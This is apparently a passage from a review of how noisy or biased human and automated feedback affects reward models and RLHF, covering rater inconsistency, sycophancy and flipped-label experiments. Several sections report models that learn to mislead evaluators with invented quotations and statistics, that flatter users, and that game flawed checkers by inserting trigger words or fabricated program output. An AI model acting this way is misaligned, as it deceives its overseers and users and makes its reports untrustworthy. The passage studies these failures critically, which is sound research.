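Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, list a noise rate of 19–37% for crowd workers, taken from Lianmin Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study of MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. But the raters in that study were mostly graduate students, and the figures show how often they disagreed with each other, not with experts. Pairs of raters agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner and 63% when a tie counted as a third possible answer. The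 19% and 37% are the corresponding disagreement rates, so the range comes from two ways of counting ties.

Gao and colleagues also list a noise rate of 15–34% for AI judges on MT-Bench. That rate assumes the human votes are correct, which is inconsistent with the estimate that 19–37% of the same votes are wrong.

The last column below shows how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters reached, calculated as (agreement − chance level) / (1 − chance level).

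| Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Agreement beyond chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's researchers and paid labellers | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Pairs of MT-Bench raters, when both pick a winner | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Pairs of MT-Bench raters, with ties as a third answer | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |
| MultiPref's crowd workers and experts, when each group agrees internally | 91% | 50% | 0.82 |

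The two 63% figures are quite different once chance is taken into account. The MultiPref figure, from Jha's 2026 study, is the highest partly because it leaves out every pair on which either group was split.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected much denser data by having 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts are borderline by design, so the raters disagree more than they would about typical ones. Features of the prompts, such as a risk of harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. For example, people who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Much of the remaining variation could be either lasting personal opinion or noise, and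 only repeated ratings can tell the two apart.

### One person, two scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PluriHarms and PRISM for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), each participant wrote a prompt and rated responses from up to four models by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses to rate at every later turn.

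Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning. They called a person's ratings of two similar prompts inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Ratings were inconsistent for 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

The PRISM figure doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the participant may have liked one response better. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. The paper gives the average difference over all 683 pairs as 23.7 points. If four fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 on average. A robustness check that applied the same similarity threshold to 43,933 pairs found 54.9% of them inconsistent.

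The stronger evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion but answers anyway | 25 | 36.5 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
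| Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion on the spot, from whatever comes to mind | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the response or the task | 4 | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

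The person who rated the Kanye answer may have been thinking of its balance when they gave it 87 and of its evasiveness when they gave it 54. Both views are reasonable. It is harder to justify giving a greeting both 10 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case partly by its type of content and by whether anyone could plausibly hold an opinion about it. This makes it almost true by definition that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other small talk were non-attitudes, a result they take as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently and that nobody can observe what the raters were thinking. Since they classified only inconsistent ratings, the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't apply to ratings in general.

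Some of the 44 cases may have a simpler explanation. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports a spike of scores at exactly 50, from participants who didn't move the slider. Four of the published examples of inconsistency, including the greeting, contain a 50. Some repeats may also be two identical responses shown side by side, since the chosen model answered twice at each later turn. For example, one participant gave 100 and 50 to the same reply about "useful tips on better investing your money", which is so specific that it is unlikely to recur in a separate conversation. Someone who has just rated one of two identical replies has little reason to move the other slider. An unmoved slider can't explain why the greeting also received a 10.

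### One request, two wordings

In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that were similar in meaning. They found seven such pairs. In three of them, they judged the two prompts to be the same request in different words:

| Request | Average harm rating of each version | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
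| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The last two rows have nearly the same share of inconsistent raters but would affect training differently. On the app, some raters scored one version much higher and others did the opposite, so the averages differ by only 1.1 points and the inconsistency behaves like random error. On the reactor, the raters' scores mostly moved in the same direction, as they would with a systematic error, and the average dropped by 14.9 points. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0.

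The drop is an error only if the two reactor prompts are equivalent. The higher-rated one asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader could reasonably think the first is about sabotage and the second about reckless engineering. One researcher judged whether the prompts were equivalent in all seven pairs.

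In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. Raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time. In about 27% of cases, they correctly scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. The 35.7% figure includes any difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency, so about 106 of its 240 cases are these correct distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues' stricter count, which excludes them, is 78 strongly inconsistent cases, or 11.6%.

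### Do inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for a connection between inconsistency and harm ratings. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many scores drawn at random from the same rater.

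The ratio is well below 1 if a rater scores prompts on the same theme alike, and near 1 if the theme makes no difference. The more consistent raters, those with below-median ratios, gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency isn't neutral noise, because inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive.

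To see how this affects majority labels, they simulated panels of five raters who call a prompt harmful if most of them score it above 50. The majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper's main claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority labels, a figure that seems to come from adding these two counts. Filtering out only the less consistent half flips 17 labels, or 11.3%.

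Some labels would have flipped even if the researchers had removed raters at random. If 100 people split 52 to 48 on a prompt, a random half of them has the opposite majority about 27% of the time, and PluriHarms includes many closely split prompts by design. The paper doesn't compare its filter with random removal, so it is unclear how many of the 17 flips are related to consistency.

The correlation has a possible explanation that doesn't involve unreliable raters. On a scale that stops at 100, people who give high scores have less room to vary. Dividing by each rater's own variance is meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale, but it doesn't fully remove this effect. Suppose two raters have exactly the same view of which prompts are worse, but one of them adds 40 points to every harmful prompt, up to the limit:

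| Rater | Scores for five prompts on one harmful theme | Scores for five harmless prompts | Inconsistency ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 | all 0 | 0.45 |
| Strict | 70, 85, 100, 100, 100 | all 0 | 0.08 |

Both raters might give the same scores again a month later, but the lenient rater looks almost six times as inconsistent. In PluriHarms, the lenient rater's scores may even be more informative, because Li and colleagues generated the prompts at 11 levels of harm. If raters notice the differences between levels, their scores will have a higher variance within a theme.

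This doesn't prove that strictness caused the correlation, and inconsistent raters may really be too permissive. Repeated ratings of identical prompts would show which explanation is right, and the answer affects what filtering does to a model. If the permissive raters are careless, removing them makes the labels more accurate, but if they have a higher threshold for harm, removing them imposes the strict raters' threshold on everyone. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

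An obvious objection to their whole argument is that the raters weren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and that it depends on the wording and type of content. The rate of large differences was 5% on the Goldman Sachs prompts and over 20% on the other two requests, which fits this reply, although scores near the bottom of the scale also have less room to vary. But a participant can pass a check and then hurry through rating a greeting because nothing depends on it, so differences between types of content don't rule out inattention.

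Better screening may not help much in either case. Age, education, politics, personality and experience of online abuse explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency among 97 raters. The ratios formed a continuous range, with no separate group of bad raters.

### Confident wording hides errors

Raters who are consistent can still share a mistake, such as trusting a response because it sounds sure of itself.

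Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by changing the tone of responses. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, or in simple or complex language, and compared the results with the models' normal responses. One group of crowd workers, instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors and other faults in 1,500 responses. The researchers also checked 300 responses for each type of fault themselves to estimate the true error rates.

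| Style of response | Share in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Share in which the researchers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught only about 57% of the errors in cautious responses, 21% in normal ones and 9% in assertive ones. The researchers' percentages have a margin of error of around ten points, because they checked 300 responses in five styles, or about 60 per style. The researchers could also have recognised the styles while checking. But the workers marked far fewer errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones, and nothing suggests that assertive responses contained fewer.

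Complex language had much less effect. Workers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded responses and 4.4% of the complex ones.

These figures already combine about four workers' answers by majority, which can cause more errors to be missed. If each worker independently notices an error 25% of the time, the combined answers flag it only about 16% of the time, counting a tie as half. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, workers agreed fairly well on factual errors (0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but workers also agree when they all overlook an error.

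The workers in that experiment weren't careless. The researchers had mixed in responses that answered a different prompt, and workers rated these below the other response more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the mismatched responses as less factual, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers' general impression of a response influences their answers to specific questions.

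A separate group rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered this score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. When people had to check for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected the errors more closely. This suggests that adding such a check is an easy way to improve the procedure, and it shows that the way researchers ask for a preference partly determines the answer.

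Perceived assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68 across responses. Good responses may sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that confidence raised the scores. If it did, a reward model trained on those scores would learn a bonus for confidence, like the length bonus in the theory. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models also differed in other ways.

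### Length and flattery

The evidence on length is mostly correlational. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until responses started to repeat themselves, but longer responses may also have contained more useful information. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. To keep length from influencing the ratings, PRISM's designers told the models to stay under 50 words.

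A bias towards length can also carry over into training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a model's responses became longer and worse when researchers trained it with a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied flattery in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had a language model describe how the responses differed in 15,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs, such as which was more truthful or agreed more with the user. They then fitted a regression to predict which response the crowd workers had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. Each worker had also written the prompt, so a response that agreed with the user agreed with the rater. Someone who rates other people's conversations has less reason to reward flattery,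 unless they share the user's views.

Sharma and colleagues also asked people to choose between responses that corrected a misconception and well-written ones that endorsed it. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. But Wen and colleagues point out that in this experiment the researchers had explicitly told the model to deceive people. The experiment therefore shows that raters can be misled by such responses, but not that ordinary training produces them.

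### Training a model to win approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether training alone, without any instruction to deceive, makes a model better at misleading its human evaluators. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through Upwork, had access to the story and three minutes to decide which option was right. In a second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could write tests and run the program.

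For the story questions, the researchers trained one model against a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward came from tests instead of human judgements. A program got full reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators typically write two or three simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators.

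Each evaluator judged responses from before and after training without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
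| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. In the first row, evaluators did worse on the trained model's answers than they would have by flipping a coin. They tried at least as hard as before, since readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The problem was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, making more errors when they judged the trained model's answers.

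On the story questions, the trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less.

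### A partial replication with the opposite result

This experiment became influential, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems when they tried to build on its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments), although the average story has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's judgement, this left too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models didn't see the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

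A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, and making things up is one of the few ways it can get more reward. In Chandna and colleagues' reproduction, the trained model gave almost the same letter to every question. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short. A limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to check.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using complete stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original experiment, it had stayed around 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. So the complete stories account for most of the gain in accuracy. Something else, perhaps the newer model or the reasoning, kept accuracy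 from falling as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. That is a fair description of their readers, who at 250 words a minute could have read only about a fifth of a typical story in three minutes. But a developer wouldn't normally hide the story from the model that has to answer questions about it, and the original paper describes its setup as standard practice without mentioning the cuts. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, and they say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. (The GPT-4o update is discussed with the other deployed systems.)

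The measurements of the evaluators are still useful. Real people with access to the story accepted over 40% of the model's wrong answers before training, and most of them after the model had learned to sound convincing. The experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether their more accurate model also became more persuasive when wrong. Evaluators' overall error rate wouldn't show this. Someone who accepted every answer from a model with 72% accuracy would miss all of its mistakes but still be wrong only 28% of the time, less often than any group of evaluators in the original experiment.

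## Experiments that add wrong labels to training data

Studies of raters can show how often people make mistakes. To find out how those mistakes affect a model, researchers need to train it with and without them, but real annotators don't supply an error-free copy of their labels. Researchers therefore start with labels they treat as correct, add errors of a known kind and amount, and compare the results.

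### Flipped preferences

Gao and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preference pairs and treated its scores as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters then wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired these responses at random. The reward model labelled the pairs, the researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and they trained the smaller model on the labelled pairs with DPO. They did this for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above the original model's.

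When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but at 50% training made the model worse. The formula for random flips predicts this pattern. Flips multiply the better response's lead by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels flipped, so going from 0% to 10% noise removes a fifth of the lead, while going from 40% to 50% removes all that is left.

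Gao and colleagues compared three ways of adding wrong labels. The first flipped every label with the same probability. The second picked the better response with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference between the true scores and γ is a temperature that sets the noise rate. Most of its errors therefore fell on close pairs. The third added a random number from a normal distribution to each score before comparing them. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate of errors matters rather than their type.

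This conclusion is narrower than it seems, because the second and third types are almost the same. A normal curve and a logistic curve have nearly the same shape. The settings that Gao and colleagues needed for each noise rate are consistent with this similarity, since the spread of the added numbers was always between 1.6 and 1.8 times the temperature from 5% to 45% noise. Dividing every gap by γ also scales all the rewards down by the same factor, which does not change the ranking of responses or the trade-offs between qualities.

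More importantly, in all three types of noise, the chance of an error for a given pair of true scores didn't depend on features of the text, such as which response was longer, more flattering or more confident. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) calls noise that does depend on such features content-aware noise, and gives a preference for length as an example. If the human pairs behind the 11-billion-parameter model contained such a preference, the experiment treated that preference as correct.

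### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference pairs after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of them. Swapping 16% of the pairs halved the average gap between the two responses' scores for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters took 33%. In theory, the gap should halve at 25% for near-ties and at 19% for pairs in which one response is truly preferred 90% of the time.

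Swapping labels at random hardly changed accuracy. Swapping 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points, and with 30% swapped, it still ranked over 61% of pairs correctly. This is mostly what the theory predicts, since random swaps shrink preferences without reversing them, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. But with a limited number of labels, the swaps also change some rankings. With 10% swapped, the model scored a different response higher on 11% of pairs.

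Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses, then scored the pick with the reward model trained without swaps. The benefit of picking shrank as the swaps increased and vanished at 50%. Even at that level, the corrupted model's own score for its pick kept rising as the number of responses grew. This would happen with any set of scores, even random ones, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

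Wu found that swapping half the labels at random raised the correlation between the model's scores and response length from 0.16 to 0.39. Labels swapped this way contain no information about length or anything else, so the model can't have learned this correlation from them. A developer who finds that a reward model favours long responses therefore can't assume that the annotators did.

The labels without swaps in this experiment can still contain errors. If the original crowd erred at random on 25% of pairs, as the earlier calculation from Bai and colleagues' agreement figures suggested, swapping 10% of the labels raises the total to 30% rather than 35%, because some swaps undo a mistake. The reward model that Wu used as the standard was also trained on the crowd's labels, so it shares any systematic mistakes in them.

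Swapping labels selectively gave a more puzzling result. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, errors concentrated on close pairs did no extra harm. One difference is that Wu reversed every one of the closest pairs, a pattern a model can learn, whereas Gao and colleagues' closest pairs were labelled at random at worst. That doesn't explain why reversing the clearest pairs did less harm, since Wu reversed every one of those too, and by the loss formula a wrong label on a clear pair should have the largest effect on training. The cause is worth investigating because real errors are also uneven. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement.

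Annotators may not notice when their labels are swapped. Wu asked 50 people to choose between responses, then sometimes showed them the one they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed the swap in only 9% of 200 cases. Annotators could therefore miss a software fault that changed their labels, though the experiment doesn't show that such swaps are common. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

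### Wrong strength or wrong direction

Some datasets also record how strongly an annotator preferred a response. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2's seven levels of preference, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They corrupted the labels with either random noise, which replaced a label with any of the seven levels, or shift noise, which moved it up or down by one level. The accuracy figures below are averages on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The second column is calculated for pairs that had a preferred response.

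| Labels changed | Preferences that random noise reverses | Accuracy, random noise | Accuracy, shift noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

The model trained with every label shifted scored slightly higher than the one trained with no labels shifted, so differences of a few points are probably chance. Random noise did more harm, although less than its nominal rate suggests. Replacing half of the labels with random levels reverses only about a fifth of the preferences, because a random level often matches the direction of the original preference.

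In the experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues, each shift went up or down with equal probability, so the shifts favoured neither response and largely averaged out. A shift of one level also can't reverse a preference, and at worst turns a slight preference into a tie. Afsharrad and colleagues call the shifts systematic and conclude that their method copes well with annotators who misjudge the scale, but the result shows only that a reward model tolerates labels with the wrong strength. A test of shared bias would have shifted labels consistently, for example by one level towards the longer response.

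### Errors a model can learn to trigger

To see how a bias of this kind affects a model, researchers need to know the true quality of every response it writes during training. This is possible in arithmetic because a program can compute the right answer. Egashira and colleagues trained two language models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used a deliberately flawed checker to assign rewards and a perfect one to measure the true success rate. The models got about 20% of the sums right before training, and about 90% after training with rewards from the perfect checker instead.

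| Flaw in the checker | What happened to the true success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Random errors at a moderate rate | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Rose much more slowly |
| Accepts answers that are close to the right one | Stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalled below the normal level |
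| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell to almost zero |

Wrongly rejecting answers mostly slowed training, since a model can learn to avoid whatever the checker rejects. When the checker rejected English, one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to write repetitive English words that the language detector did not recognize as English.

Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. With "Certainly", the model opened with that word and otherwise worked through the sum as usual. Once nearly every response contained the word, right and wrong answers earned the same full reward. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like Python code, then made up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.05 instead of 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker.

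Egashira and colleagues trace the difference to the triggers' conditional advantage. To calculate it, they take each response's true reward, subtract the average reward for that problem and divide by the standard deviation for that problem, then average the results over the responses that contain the trigger. Suppose 20% of the responses to each problem are right, which makes the standard deviation 0.4. If responses containing the trigger are right 30% of the time, its conditional advantage is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4, or 0.25. If they are right only 5% of the time, it is −0.375.

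The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers and found that the outcome depended on two things:

| | Trigger tends to come with right answers | Trigger tends to come with wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common before training | Success rate stalls | Success rate collapses |
| Rare before training | Trigger spreads, success rate stalls | Trigger fades, little effect |

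The bottom-right cell is surprising because a phrase that always earns the full reward should spread, however rare it is. It probably didn't spread because the model was also learning to solve the sums. Correct working became more common and replaced rare habits that went with wrong answers before the model had earned many rewards from them.

### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

A developer would normally test a checker, or a crowd, on the model's responses before training. Egashira and colleagues' results show that this test can be badly misleading. The checker that rejected English was wrong about nearly every correct answer at first, yet the model still learned, while the "python" trigger caused few errors at first but ruined the model.

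The clearest comparison is between a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one on either side and a checker that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker started with fewer errors, because it accepted only some of the wrong answers that the two-sided one did, but training with it gave worse results, especially for the larger model. The researchers suggest that errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle of the rewarded range, while errors on one side push the model towards answers that are always too high or always too low.

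Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to restore most of the progress in the runs that had stalled. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the model still produced the trigger, but now together with correct working, so a good final score doesn't prove that a model has stopped exploiting a flaw.

### Harmless at 40% or destructive?

Two studies of wrong rewards in maths training seem to contradict each other. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B but rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on a random 40% of questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the flipped rewards. Lv and colleagues conclude that models with strong reasoning ability are surprisingly robust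 to noise. Zhu and Kang (2026) concluded the opposite in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

Zhu and Kang began with a dataset in which Shao and colleagues had replaced the answer key with a model's own wrong answers. Training on this dataset had worked almost as well as training on the correct key. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, in some cases because a problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. After they removed these right answers, a model trained entirely on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on right answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

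This discovery undermines Shao and colleagues' result but doesn't affect that of Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards themselves. The measured losses are also similar. Zhu and Kang's models lost about 3 points on MATH-500 when half of the answer key was wrong, and Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the loss with. A loss of 3.8 points is small compared with a rise of about 70 points. But Lv and colleagues also trained a model without checking its answers, rewarding it for phrases such as "first, I need to". It peaked at 70.2%, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room to answer. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on correct rewards. Checking the answers added only 5.6 points to the peak score, and flipping 40% of the rewards removed about two thirds of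 that gain.

The type of error also matters, and Gupta and Joshi consider it the main explanation. When Lv and colleagues flipped a question, they rewarded every wrong answer to it, which spread the reward over many unrelated mistakes. Zhu and Kang's wrong key rewarded one particular mistake that the model already tended to make. Their model received 149% more reward on the wrong key than on the right one because it could repeat its own errors, and so it explored fewer alternatives. Yet rewarding one particular mistake isn't worse at every error rate. Training with a completely wrong key still improved the model's single-attempt score, whereas Lv and colleagues' training already failed at 50% flips, where Rad and colleagues' factor J is zero.

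The results also depend on which model the researchers train. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, even though the resulting J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. They argue that a model with such weak reasoning is of limited interest, which is reasonable if the aim is to build a maths model, but it means the finding doesn't apply to language models in general. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which Zhu and Kang trained, can complete over half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, so it has probably seen them before. Zhu and Kang therefore added competition problems published after the model's last update.

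Details of the training procedure can also change the result. Lv and colleagues flipped all the responses to a question together, arguing that flipping them one by one would make little difference. But in Plesner's coding experiments, which Gupta and Joshi review, individual flips did more harm. Flipping 10% of individual responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. Gupta and Joshi also review experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That team penalised drift from the original model but left out the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points.

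These differences make the two results compatible, but it is unclear how much each one contributes because the teams used different models, algorithms and errors.

Zhu and Kang's other experiment is closer to ordinary annotation because it used real human mistakes, so nobody had to choose their type or rate. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. They corrected these and trained five large models on both versions. Accuracy was between 5.7% and 12.1% lower with the original labels. But the models made ten passes through only 600 examples, and this repetition may have made the mistakes more harmful than they would be in a larger dataset.

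### From checkers to people

In RLHF, the policy learns from a reward model, which always gives the same score to the same response. Random annotator mistakes may average out while the reward model trains, but any errors that remain are consistent, so the policy can learn to exploit them. Lv and colleagues' flips were random throughout training, so they resemble careless labels used to train a reward model more than the rewards it produces.

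Lv and colleagues tested this second stage. They saved a reward model at three points in its training on human preferences, when it was 65%, 75% and 85% accurate, and trained a policy with each version. GPT-4o then compared the policies' answers to 200 questions. The policy from the 85% version beat the one from the 75% version by a net 4% of comparisons, which is within the margin of error for so few questions, and beat the one from the 65% version by about 25%. However, the comparison doesn't show what wrong labels would have done, because the less accurate versions were less accurate due to having had less training. Their scores also varied less, which by itself slows a policy's learning.

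Egashira and colleagues' explanation should carry over better, because it depends only on how often a rewarded feature occurs and whether it comes with good answers. If annotators like confident wording, the effect on the policy should depend on whether its confident responses are better or worse than its other responses. This is harder to work out for human feedback, because a developer needs trusted judgements of the policy's own responses, while Egashira and colleagues could compute every answer.

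People's biases are also weaker than the flaws in these checkers. "Certainly" earned full marks every time, whereas an annotator who likes long answers will still reject some of them. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The usual penalty for drift also limits how far a policy can exploit a bias.

Experiments with preferences between pairs are less clear-cut. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on comparisons of short movement clips, with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong. In some settings, errors that depended on the movements harmed a method designed to filter out wrong labels more than uniform errors did. For a walking robot, however, errors that depended on how hard its joints worked did less harm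 than uniform ones, and the difference grew as the share of wrong labels rose. A pattern in the errors can make them easier for a filter to detect, as well as easier for a model to learn.

Language models that act as judges are closer to human raters, because they can be biased toward a feature without rewarding it every time. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers gave such judges eight biases and trained policies against them. The policies exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Among the six, they took longer to find those less related to the task.

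## Experiments with careless and hostile users

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose how many labels to corrupt but didn't tie those labels to particular users. In practice, someone who gives one bad label often gives more. This matters most for chat products, whose developers can't vet the people who give feedback. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether a developer can use people's track records to separate helpful users ("helpers") from careless or hostile ones ("trolls").

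### Simulated helpers and trolls

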